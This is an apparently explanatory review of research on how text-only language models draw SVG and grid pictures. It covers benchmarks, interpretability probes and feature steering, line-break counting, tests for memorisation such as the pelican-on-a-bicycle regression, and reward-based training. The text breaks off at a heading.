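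The scores in the table are weak evidence of whether the drawings were accurate. Fractals aren't pictures of any object, yet they raised the score from 4% to 24%, and Shaders-21k did better than drawings of a thousand common objects. Sharma and colleagues think the drawings fell behind because most of them lack texture. The network evidently benefits from rich and varied images whether or not they show real objects, so a drawing of a bicycle with its chain in the wrong place might have been as useful as a correct one.

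The researchers couldn't trace where the models' visual knowledge came from, because they had no access to the training data. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, addressed this by training sixteen copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of text. They then connected each copy to a vision system and trained it further on captioned images. On questions about skills such as counting and judging spatial arrangement, the best copies had started with code, mathematics, academic writing, or text about the arts or food. In further experiments, a small amount of text describing the visual world was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping. Text that involves reasoning, such as code and mathematics, remained useful in larger amounts. None of these models had to draw, and all of them had trained on images before the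 test, so the results show which texts prepare a model for vision but not which ones teach it to draw.

### Separating code from composition

Nedungadi and colleagues designed a benchmark, AM-Bench, to find out why a drawing fails. They tested eight models with 8 to 34 billion parameters, trained only on text and code. The models drew on a grid of 24 by 24 cells with six commands, which fill the canvas, colour one cell, or draw a rectangle, circle, line or polygon. The researchers invented these commands and explained them in the prompt so that a model couldn't just reproduce a memorised SVG file.

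In the first task, the prompt stated the whole geometry, for example a red circle centred at row 12 and column 12 with a radius of 10 cells. It never said what the picture showed, because the word "sun" might have led a model to draw a familiar sun instead of the one described. For each part i of the picture, the score compares the correct region R with the region G that the model drew:

overlap = average over parts of |Rᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / |Rᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|.

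This is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a model draws a 10-by-10 square one cell too far to the right, the regions share 90 cells and cover 110, so the score is 0.82. Shapes placed at random averaged 0.07. Every model had a median of 1.0, so a typical drawing was exactly right.

In the second task, a model had to choose the layout itself. The 150 prompts asked for simple shapes and patterns, recognisable things such as flags and cats, or compositions with several elements. Each model made 11 drawings for each prompt. No single layout was correct, so two vision-language models rated the drawings from 0 to 5 for shape, colour, position, completeness and overall match.

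| Model | Mean overlap, geometry stated | Layout score, judge 1 | Layout score, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.99 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.99 | 3.44 | 4.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1.00 | 3.30 | 4.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.99 | 2.92 | 3.83 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.99 | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 2.41 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 2.03 | 3.12 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.98 | 1.75 | 2.87 |

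CodeLlama copied stated geometry almost perfectly, so it could use the drawing commands, but it came last when it had to decide where things go. In up to 27% of its attempts, depending on the group, it filled nearly the whole canvas with one colour. The differences between models therefore come mostly from how well they compose a picture rather than how well they write the code for it.

Huang and colleagues' grid task falls between these two tasks, because its prompts stated the relations between items but not their coordinates. Even GPT-4.1 got only about half of the relations right. This suggests that turning relations into coordinates is a substantial part of the difficulty, though the comparison is rough because the grids also required careful spacing of characters.

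The layout scores also don't measure unstated knowledge alone, because many prompts described much of the picture. One asked for a traffic light and specified a tall dark rectangle with red, yellow and green circles in order from top to bottom. The compositions, which should have been hardest, scored slightly higher on average than the recognisable things (2.69 against 2.45 from the first judge). Nedungadi and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid, which has too few cells for the fine detail of a real object. Another likely reason is that a composition prompt, such as one for a small hexagon inside a large one, already states the layout.

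The scores for everyday objects, which are the most relevant to what writers leave out, were among the lowest, at 1.97 from the first judge and 2.85 from the second. A smaller test of stated geometry included a bicycle. Two models got it partly wrong, but only because the instructions hadn't explained how to draw an unfilled circle, so the models drew rings as solid discs.

### A more familiar format

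In a second experiment, the same models drew the same 150 prompts in SVG. Ordinary SVG pictures are much sharper than a 24-by-24 grid, so the researchers reduced them to that size before the judge scored them. All eight models did better in SVG, by 0.37 points on average. Without the reduction in size, the gain would have been 0.49.

One explanation is practice, since the models had probably trained on many SVG files but had never come across the invented commands. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples of drawing grids, the share of relations it got right rose from 29% to 68%, even though the examples taught it nothing about what real objects look like. Nedungadi and colleagues favour practice as the explanation and suggest that CodeLlama gained most, at 0.76 points, because its training data contained more SVG. They have no count of the SVG files in each model's training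 data to support this.

The other explanation is that SVG is a better medium. It has ellipses and smooth curves, and its canvas in this experiment was 512 units wide, which allows much finer positioning than 24 cells. Shrinking the finished picture removes the extra sharpness, but a cat may still be easier to compose from curves than from polygons on a small grid. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the models commands that do exactly what SVG does but have unfamiliar names and a different syntax.

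The three best models scored only 0.09 to 0.15 points higher with SVG than with the invented commands, and for two of them the difference could be due to chance. If they could draw only by reproducing memorised SVG, they should have done very badly with the invented commands. They must have applied most of what they knew about layout to a format they had just read about. The scores don't show how they learned it, since what a model learns from labelled SVG files could carry over to other formats.

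### What is readable before the drawing starts

In the third experiment, the researchers looked for a plan in each model's activations before it wrote any code. They divided the canvas into 36 squares and calculated how often each model drew something in each square over repeated attempts at the same prompt. They trained linear probes to predict these frequencies from the activations. For all eight models, the probes' predictions were better than predictions based only on the words of the prompt, with an R² that was higher by 0.16 on average.

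A probe could succeed because a model has its own plan or because the prompt suggests a similar layout to any model. Nedungadi and colleagues separated these possibilities for the two models they examined further by comparing each with the other seven. Suppose the other seven models put something in the top right square in 70% of their drawings of a house and a sun, and the model being examined does so in 90%. The shared part is then 0.7 and the model's own part is 0.2.

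| | GLM-4 32B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part, predicted from the prompt's words | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Shared part, predicted from activations | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Model's own part, predicted from activations | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Highest possible R² for the model's own part | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The probes predicted the shared layout fairly well but couldn't predict at all how a model's own drawings differed from it. Random variation doesn't explain that failure, because each model's attempts were consistent enough for a perfect probe to reach the R² in the last row. The success with the shared layout matters more here, because it shows that before writing any coordinates, the models already represented something about where things go that simple counts of the prompt's words don't contain.

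The second result is less conclusive because the researchers had only 145 prompts and a linear probe can miss information that a model has, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did.

The researchers also tested how moving a shape midway through a drawing affects what the model does next. They cut off the same two models' programs after the first drawing command, added the model's own next command either unchanged or with different coordinates, and had the model continue. The two versions differed only in the digits of those coordinates, so any change in behaviour had to come from the shape's position.

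The results are clearest for pictures that the added command would have completed. With the shape in its original place, GLM-4 32B kept drawing 44% of the time and Gemma 2 27B only 2.5%. With the shape moved to an area the model had left empty, typically about nine cells away, these figures rose to 85% and 41%. Moving it about four cells had a smaller effect.

Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models compose a picture step by step, responding to what is already on the canvas, rather than carrying out a fixed plan. The experiment shows that the models take account of where earlier shapes are. It is weaker evidence about planning, since a model with a plan would also keep drawing if someone moved a shape, to repair the picture. Such a model should tend to redraw the moved shape in its old place. Gemma showed some tendency to do this, but GLM-4 didn't. An experiment that changed the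 activations, as Li and colleagues did with Othello, would test more directly whether the models use the layout that the probes can read.

### Small models, coarse pictures and text about images

AM-Bench covers only fairly small models, and its results may not apply to larger ones. Testing current commercial models wouldn't show what larger models can learn from text alone, because the leading ones also train on images. A 24-by-24 grid is also too coarse for many of the most revealing details. If each wheel of a bicycle is nine cells across, six columns remain for everything else, and a chain may be only one cell thick.

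The judges are another weakness. They ranked the eight models in the same order, but the second gave scores about 0.9 points higher, and their ratings of individual drawings correlated at only about 0.5. As a check, two people compared 350 pairs of drawings and agreed on 71%. When both preferred the same drawing and a judge also had a preference, the first judge agreed with them 82% of the time and the second 77%. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than any single score, and a score of 3.57 doesn't mean that a model draws 71% as well as it could.

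It is also unclear what "text-only" excludes. Besides people's captions, the training text may have included text and drawing code from other models that do process images. *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), the developers' page for the best model in the test, states that its 15 trillion tokens of training data included a substantial amount of synthetic data for reasoning, but not which models generated it. The same page displays the model's SVG drawings, so the developers clearly cared about this skill. A text-only model could have learned some layouts from the output of a model that had learned them from images. Researchers could rule this out by training a model only on text from before image-trained chatbots became common, though that text would still include people's captions.

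## What a model represents when it reads or writes a text picture

A linear probe can detect only the properties researchers train it to detect. Nedungadi and colleagues looked for a coarse layout, and found the one the prompt implies but not that of the particular drawing the model would go on to write. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have studied text pictures with a method that doesn't require them to choose the properties in advance.

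### How to find a feature

The method assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. The more strongly the concept is present, the larger the multiple of that list in the model's activations. Researchers call these directions features. For example, the activations at the word for "eye" in a French sentence might be roughly three times an "eye" direction plus twice a "French" direction. A model can have far more features than there are numbers in its activations, as long as few are active at once, so nobody can find the features by looking at the numbers one at a time.

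Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for the features of Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions. If x is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ,

where b is a constant list, dᵢ is the direction of feature i (scaled to length 1) and fᵢ is how active that feature is. The autoencoder computes fᵢ as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises

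‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. After training, researchers work out what a feature represents from the passages that activate it most.

The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text. The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the researchers had no rigorous way to check whether the features capture what the model computes. A partial check is steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

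### When a circle becomes an eye

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied this method to drawings. They had Claude make smiley faces in SVG and in ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters), deleted every comment and description, and recorded which features were active as Claude 3.5 Haiku processed the code. One feature that responds to prose about eyes, in several languages, also responded to the eyes in both drawings, which were small circles in the SVG file and @ signs in the ASCII face.

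The same shapes didn't activate the feature on their own. An @ sign activated it only after the top of a head, which could be as simple as an underscore and a few slashes. In SVG, a larger circle for the face had to come first. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face in the code, the activation disappeared, even though the rest of the face was complete.

This happens because a language model processes text from start to finish, so its activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. At the start of a file, a small circle could represent anything. A person looking at the finished picture sees all the shapes at once, so the order of the code matters to her only if one shape covers another.

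### Two dogs and a pelican

Tarng and colleagues next gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as a chatbot) a drawing of a dog, also made by a language model. Features for the eyes, nose and mouth responded most strongly to the right shapes, though the eye feature also responded to the ears and nose. Four lines of code drew the eyes and pupils. When the researchers moved the line for one eye ahead of the code for the dog's body, the eye feature responded less to that line but still responded to the other eye and the pupils.

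The feature for mouths and lips was less reliable. It responded most to a curve that formed one side of the dog's muzzle. It also responded slightly to the start of the line that drew the tail, but stopped when the tail's coordinates began, so the model was evidently using the numbers. But when Tarng and colleagues moved the curves away from the eyes in the code, the feature responded most to the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle whose place in the picture had not changed. The model therefore seems to interpret a shape partly by what usually follows the eyes in a file. Tarng and colleagues leave open whether the collar's shape or its closeness to the eyes caused the mistake.

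A drawing made by a language model is likely to be typical of drawings in its training data, so the researchers also tried a dog that a person had drawn. They found similar features for its eyes, mouth, legs and head. No nose feature responded at first, because the artist had drawn the nose before the eyes. When the researchers moved the nose after the eyes, one did. On a drawing of Willison's pelican riding a bicycle, features for wheels, feet and a tail responded to the corresponding parts, and one for soft or fluffy textures responded to the wings.

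### Turning a smile into a frown

A feature that responds to a smile doesn't necessarily help the model draw one. To test whether it does, Tarng and colleagues gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model an unlabelled SVG smiley face, with the eyes and mouth at the same coordinates as in the earlier SVG example, and asked for a simple drawing in a similar style. Without steering, the model copied the face but placed the smile slightly lower.

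They then steered with features they had found from ordinary sentences about things such as smiles and cats. The most effective features raise the probability of a particular word, such as "smile". Subtracting the "say smile" feature produced a frown in both SVG and ASCII, and subtracting about half as much produced a straight mouth. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and adding a "say wrinkles" feature gave it wrinkles.

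Steering with a direction that the researchers had identified from prose reduced the y coordinate of the middle of the mouth in a drawing, which is the change a frown needs. This is better evidence of a link between words and shapes than the activations alone. But frowning and straight-mouthed faces are also common drawings, and steering might have made the model reproduce a different one from memory. Steering a drawing that has no familiar frowning version, such as a face lying on its side, would be more informative.

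### Where the link could have come from

The researchers removed the labels from the drawings, so the model can't have read the answer in its input. But it could have read the answer in its training data, which probably contains many smiley faces with a comment such as "eyes" above two circles. A model might well develop a feature that responds to both the word and the circles whether it learned from those files or, as the second view suggests, inferred the connection from unlabelled drawings and prose.

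The models could also have learned the connection from images. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost certainly trained on images, although it launched without image input. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* says only that it would "initially launch" that way, and Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, notes that Anthropic added image input in February 2025. Google Cloud's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* lists images as an input for the original model, the version dated October 2024. Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images. Researchers could avoid this problem by repeating the study on Olmo 3, a text-only model, and searching its public training data for labelled faces.

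Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They studied a handful of drawings and don't report how often the features respond to the wrong shapes, such as an electrical socket, which can also be drawn as two small circles inside a large one. They also didn't investigate how the model gets from coordinates to an "eye" feature, or whether it forms an overall picture before it draws.

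### Predicting the end of a line

Another Anthropic study examined how a model predicts line breaks, which are much simpler than a face, and explained most of the intermediate steps. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict such text well, a model must predict where each line will end.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with a limit of 50 characters per line. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. The third has 42 so far, and the next word is the name of the element with atomic number 13. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the next token should be a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits.

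The text never states the line-length limit. It must be at least 49 characters, because the first line has 49, and at most 52, because adding the next word, "the", would have made that line 53. A person would see the right-hand edge. The model receives only a number for each token, and that number doesn't specify how many characters the token has.

The researchers broke ordinary prose into lines at 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

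### How the model keeps count

The list of numbers that initially represents each token includes the token's approximate length. Attention heads in the first layer use this to estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. Each head makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and corrects it if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual. The combined estimate of five heads has an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises it to 0.97. The model measures the length of earlier lines in a similar way and stores it at the line breaks.

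Haiku represents a line's running character count as a position on a twisting curve, rather than as a single number that grows. The curve for counts from 1 to 150 lies almost entirely in six dimensions. Ten features each cover one stretch of it, for example from about 35 to 55 characters.

The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the width. In a simplified version, the count i is at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and the width k is at 2k degrees. An attention head can rotate all the counts by a fixed angle before comparing them with the width. If it rotates them by 10 degrees, the result of the comparison is

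cos(2k − 2i − 10),

which is highest when k − i = 5. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak near the end of a line.

The peak in this version is broad, since the result is still 0.87 when 20 characters remain. Haiku does better because its curve has extra bends and it uses several heads with different rotations. One head has similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the others distinguish these cases.

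Later layers combine the number of characters remaining with the length of the word the model is about to predict. These two quantities vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature responds when the next word would make the line too long. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum".

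### Changing the count

To test this explanation, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the six dimensions that contain the count. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. They then changed the count without changing the text. At the end of the aluminum example, they replaced the activations a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ₄₂ is the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c is the average at some other count c. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. Changing the estimate of the characters remaining had a similar effect.

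They also used the explanation to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to the symbol @@ instead. When the researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs came mainly from code, and they also tended to draw the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break the most.

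Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. But they explained far more of the process than anyone has for drawings, and their interventions showed that the model uses the count.

### The same skill in text-only models

Haiku was trained on images, so here too the skill may come from pictures of pages, which show where lines end. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports the same skill in models trained only on text, which makes this explanation unlikely. The tests used lines of up to 150 characters and linear probes to predict how far along the line each token was.

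| Text-only model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Highest R² for position in the line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (several sizes) | 12–20% | 0.36 (one size) |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 |

Pythia 410M did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has more than three times as many parameters. T-Tech suggests that the amount of text with fixed line widths in a model's training data matters more than the model's size, but did not test this by training models on different data. The layers where the count was clearest came later in these models than in Haiku. The probes can't show that the models use the count.

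An explicit shortcut probably doesn't explain this skill. Some documents state a line width, such as style guides for programmers, but a model that knew the limit would still have to work out how much of the line it had used. Haiku even has features for how much space remained when a line ended. These help it predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit in that space, a clue that hardly anyone would think to write down.

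Line breaks are therefore a clear case of a model learning structure that text contains but doesn't describe. They are also an unusually favourable case because, as with Othello, training soon penalises the model's mistakes.

Other quantities may be harder to represent so neatly. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves for the depth of nested brackets, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found clean curves when a model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens, but more complicated or incoherent patterns when it had to combine information from different positions or work out what the text meant. A model has to do both to decide where a bicycle's pedals go.

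## Whether labelled examples and training on the test explain the drawings

A model that puts a bicycle's pedals in the right place may have inferred where they go, or it may have learned this from labelled drawings. If it learned this from labelled drawings, it should draw much worse after researchers retrain it without the labels, and it should fail when the task changes. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Giving a finished model some unlabelled drawings and asking what they show takes much less, and it tests a related question.

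### Reading drawings without labels

*Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave models the code for 1,085 SVG pictures, without the pictures, and asked four multiple-choice questions about each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 67% right, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 89% on questions about colours, which the code states, but only 51% on questions about what the whole picture showed. GPT-4o got 79% on the whole-picture questions, but it had helped to write the questions.

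The models may have seen some of these files in training. To check, Qiu and colleagues shifted and slightly rotated each picture by rewriting its coordinates, which changed the numbers throughout the code. Claude's score fell only to 65%, which they take as evidence against memorisation. However, the colours and the order of the shapes stayed the same, so a model might still have recognised a file.

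The models did far worse on 1,000 handwritten digits, which consist only of irregular outlines. A 1 is a long thin loop instead of a line. Six models, including GPT-4o, identified 10% to 13% of the digits, when guessing would get 10%. People recognise the same digits easily from the pictures. These scores date from 2024, so they don't describe current models, but they show that a model could answer questions about the parts of many drawings without being able to recognise an unfamiliar outline.

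The models may have failed on the digits because they had no labels to go by, as someone who holds the third view could argue, or because the digits lack the circles and rectangles that make up most simple drawings. The second explanation fits with Claude's "eye" feature, which responded to unlabelled circles in a face. The result also doesn't show what a model would learn without labels, since they were missing only from the test and the models' training data probably contained plenty of labelled drawings.

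Qiu and colleagues also tried adding labels. They had GPT-4o describe 72,000 SVG pictures and used the descriptions to train Llama 3.1 8B further. After 55,000 examples, its score on the multiple-choice questions had risen from 46.7% to 51.4%. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.4% without this training. Adding labels therefore helped less than using a larger model, at least for reading drawings.

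### Drawing things upside down

Changing the task is a more direct test of whether a model depends on familiar examples. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to draw 100 objects in Processing, a programming language for graphics. They then asked for the same objects flipped vertically or rotated, and banned commands that would do this automatically. A model that can place an object's parts correctly needs only simple arithmetic to make these changes. For example, flipping a picture vertically on a canvas 100 units high changes each y to 100 − y. The table shows how often people judged the drawings correct.

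| Model | Upright | Flipped | Rotated 90° | Rotated 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 57% | 59% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 19% | 9% | 8% |
| Claude 1.3 | 42% | 13% | 15% | 13% |

In general, GPT-4 correctly interpreted the instruction to flip a picture. When the researchers also asked for a line at the top of the canvas, it flipped the line correctly 99% of the time. Yet it often left the object upright, as with a house and a penguin, or drew a worse version of it, as with a cake and a unicorn. The result for 90-degree rotations is less clear, because GPT-4 rotated the line correctly only 55% of the time.

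The decline was much larger for objects that have a usual way up. GPT-4's score on these fell from 90% to 45% when the model had to flip them, while its score on other objects fell only from 72% to 69%. That smaller drop probably understates the difficulty of flipping, since an object such as a ball looks the same whether or not the model flipped it.

Another test in the study suggests that familiarity matters. The researchers described the positions of three objects using compass directions and asked GPT-4 for their coordinates. When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4 placed all three correctly 98% of the time with the usual directions, 71% with north and south swapped, and 23% with east and west swapped. The two swaps are equally difficult in principle, but some plotting software measures y downward, as SVG does, so GPT-4 had probably trained on many examples that resemble the north-south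 swap.

These results partly support the third view. GPT-4 still correctly drew 45% of flipped objects that have a usual way up, which it couldn't have done by copying upright drawings. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. A person in a hurry might also draw an upside-down penguin worse than an upright one.

### Why a pelican on a bicycle

Another way to change the task is to ask for an unlikely subject. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He was fairly sure that no SVG file of a pelican on a bicycle was in the training data yet. This is much less certain now, because the test has become famous and a good pelican is useful publicity for a new model.

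People often ask Willison how he knows that developers aren't training their models for his test. Willison (2025) replied that they would get caught, because if a model drew an excellent pelican, he would ask it to draw other animals and vehicles. He added that even the best models' pelicans still looked awful. The examples that he and others had published were therefore mostly bad, and a model that copied them would have drawn a bad pelican.

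### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran this check systematically. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like Willison's. Seven models drew each combination three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Three models came from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) and four from American ones (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5). Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three scores.

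The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd out of 48 combinations. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles. These rankings don't rule out training on the test, because pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycles. So Castillo needed to check whether any model drew the famous combination better than its difficulty and the model's other drawings would suggest.

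He used a regression, which we can write as

score = a + b + p · P + c · B + x · P · B + error.

Here a is how well the model draws in general, and b is how well models on average draw that combination of animal and vehicle. P is 1 if the drawing is of a pelican and 0 if it isn't, and B is the same for bicycles. The regression estimates p, c and x separately for each model. They measure the model's special advantage, relative to the average model, with pelicans, with bicycles, and with the two together. If a developer had trained on Willison's exact prompt, the effect should be easiest to notice in x.

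The invented scores below show how this works.

| | Average model | One model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a boat | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Pelican on a boat | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Cat on a bicycle | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Pelican on a bicycle | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

This model is 0.2 points better than average at everything, so it has no special advantage with pelicans or bicycles. It gains a further 0.3 points on top of that for the pelican riding a bicycle, so x is 0.3. The regression detects this even though the model's score for that combination is its joint lowest.

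None of the seven real models had a statistically significant gain of this kind. The largest was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 12% of the time. The effects for pelicans were all between −0.11 and 0.14. Of the 21 effects Castillo estimated, only one had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. It was a gain of 0.27 points on bicycles for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and we should expect about one such result by chance.

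He also looked for signs of a memorised scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and this was the only combination in which every drawing faced the same way. However, most of the other animals also faced right. A bicycle's chain is on its right side, so bicycles face right in pictures that show the chain, and models could have learned this from ordinary pictures of bicycles. Willison (2026) called Castillo's experiment excellent and said his own spot checks had been far less thorough.

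### What the experiment could not detect

Each model drew the famous combination only three times, so the estimates are imprecise. For GLM-5.2, a gain of 0.35 points with a p-value of 0.12 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. Training on the test could have produced a moderate gain that these data can't detect.

The judge may also have missed the details that matter most. *SVGEval* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge fairly well whether an SVG picture fits its description and looks attractive, but judge its geometry and layout poorly, even when given both the code and the picture. Castillo's judge might therefore have given little extra credit to a model that had learned to put a pelican's feet exactly on the pedals.

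A more basic limitation is that the regression compares each model with the others. Suppose all seven developers had trained on Willison's prompt and their models' scores had each risen by half a point. The average score for the combination would rise by the same amount, b would include the whole gain, and x would be zero for every model. The combination's low ranking is some evidence against this, but not conclusive, because it might have ranked last without the training.

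The regression would also fail to detect general training on SVG. Such training would raise a model's scores on all 48 combinations and so increase *a*, as would any other cause of being good at drawing. Castillo thinks this kind of training is more plausible than training on pelicans, and he writes that Google DeepMind does it openly.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that no model had an obvious special advantage on the test. It is much weaker evidence against the third view, because on that view a model doesn't need to have trained on a file that shows a pelican on a bicycle. Labelled drawings of birds, bicycles and riders might be enough, and general SVG training could supply them.

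### Training a model with scores for its pictures

Commercial developers publish little about how they teach models to draw, but academic researchers have described methods in detail. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-7B, a small text-only model that drew very badly, and trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that score well. They used 95,026 captions, half from photographs and half from illustrations.

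For each caption, the model writes several SVG files, and a program renders them as pictures. A file that doesn't work scores zero. For the rest, SigLIP, a vision model similar to CLIP, converts the caption and the picture into two lists of numbers, t and v. The score is

R = ½ (cos(t, v) + 1),

which is higher the better the picture matches the caption. The training program then compares each drawing with the others for the same caption:

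Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R.

If four drawings of a pelican score 0.55, 0.56, 0.57 and 0.60, their values of A are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the choices that produced the last drawing more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. The model is never given an example of good SVG code during this process, and it never processes a picture.

Chen and colleagues then asked a judge model whether the drawings had the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects, and combined the answers into a composition score. They also measured how well another model could answer questions about the drawings.

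| Model | Composition (out of 100) | Answers about the drawings (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B before training | 8.8 | 0.325 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after training | 60.8 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4o | 48.3 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4 | 0.462 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 84.8 | 0.584 |

Qwen's score for position alone rose from 6.4 to 57.1. Qwen could have learned from SigLIP where things go, or it could have known this already and learned to express it in code. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation and call the process "implicit distillation", because SigLIP's scores pass on some of what it learned from images. They estimate that an early version of the model would need roughly a million attempts at a drawing to match what 1,000 steps of training achieved, which suggests that training did more than bring out an existing skill. But they measured this with SigLIP itself, so part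 of the gain could come from learning what SigLIP scores highly.

The model's code also changed in a way that fits the second explanation. The model usually writes a short comment naming a part, then the shapes for that part. Early in training it drew a motorcycle as four badly placed parts. Later it used eight parts and placed them well, still with the same few kinds of shape.

Either way, this training makes "text-only" harder to define. The model has still never processed an image, but SigLIP has, and much of the model's drawing ability comes from training on SigLIP's scores. So its drawings no longer show what it could have learned from text alone.

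### Labelled drawings and a look at the result

In *IntroSVG*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both labelled drawings and feedback on the rendered picture. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images, on about 200,000 descriptions paired with SVG code. They also had GPT-4o criticise 50,000 drawings by an early version, and trained the model to write its own criticisms and correct its code in response. They then trained it to prefer the drawings that GPT-4o rated more highly. The finished model draws a picture, examines the result and revises the code up to three times.

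The table gives two measures. FID compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and lower is better. For the CLIP score, higher is better.

| Stage | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.10 | 0.237 |
| After labelled drawings and corrections | 30.15 | 0.247 |
| After training on preferences | 29.76 | 0.248 |
| With up to three revisions | 26.18 | 0.253 |

Most of the improvement in FID came from the training stage that used the labelled drawings, which seems to support the third view. But the match between pictures and descriptions improved only slightly and stayed below GPT-4o's score of 0.275. The test pictures came from the same three collections as the training drawings, so the model seems to have learned from the labelled examples mainly what drawings in those collections look like, and much less about what each description requires.

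Wang and colleagues also found that the format of the training files strongly affects whether a model's drawings render. When they trained a smaller model on the original files, only 68% of its drawings rendered. After they rewrote the files with whole-number coordinates and a single set of commands, 99% did. A model can evidently fail to draw an object because of the format of its training files rather than a lack of knowledge about the object.

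Looking at the result can help models without this special training. Over three rounds of revision, Grok-4's FID fell from 41.4 to 32.9. *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* (Willison, 2025) describes an informal test by Robert Glaser, who let models render their pelicans and try again. After four rounds, Claude Opus 4.1's bicycle had visible pedals, more spokes and a water bottle. A text-only model can't use this visual feedback, but it can reread its own code, as the models in Sharma and colleagues' experiment did.

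### Drawings in late 2026

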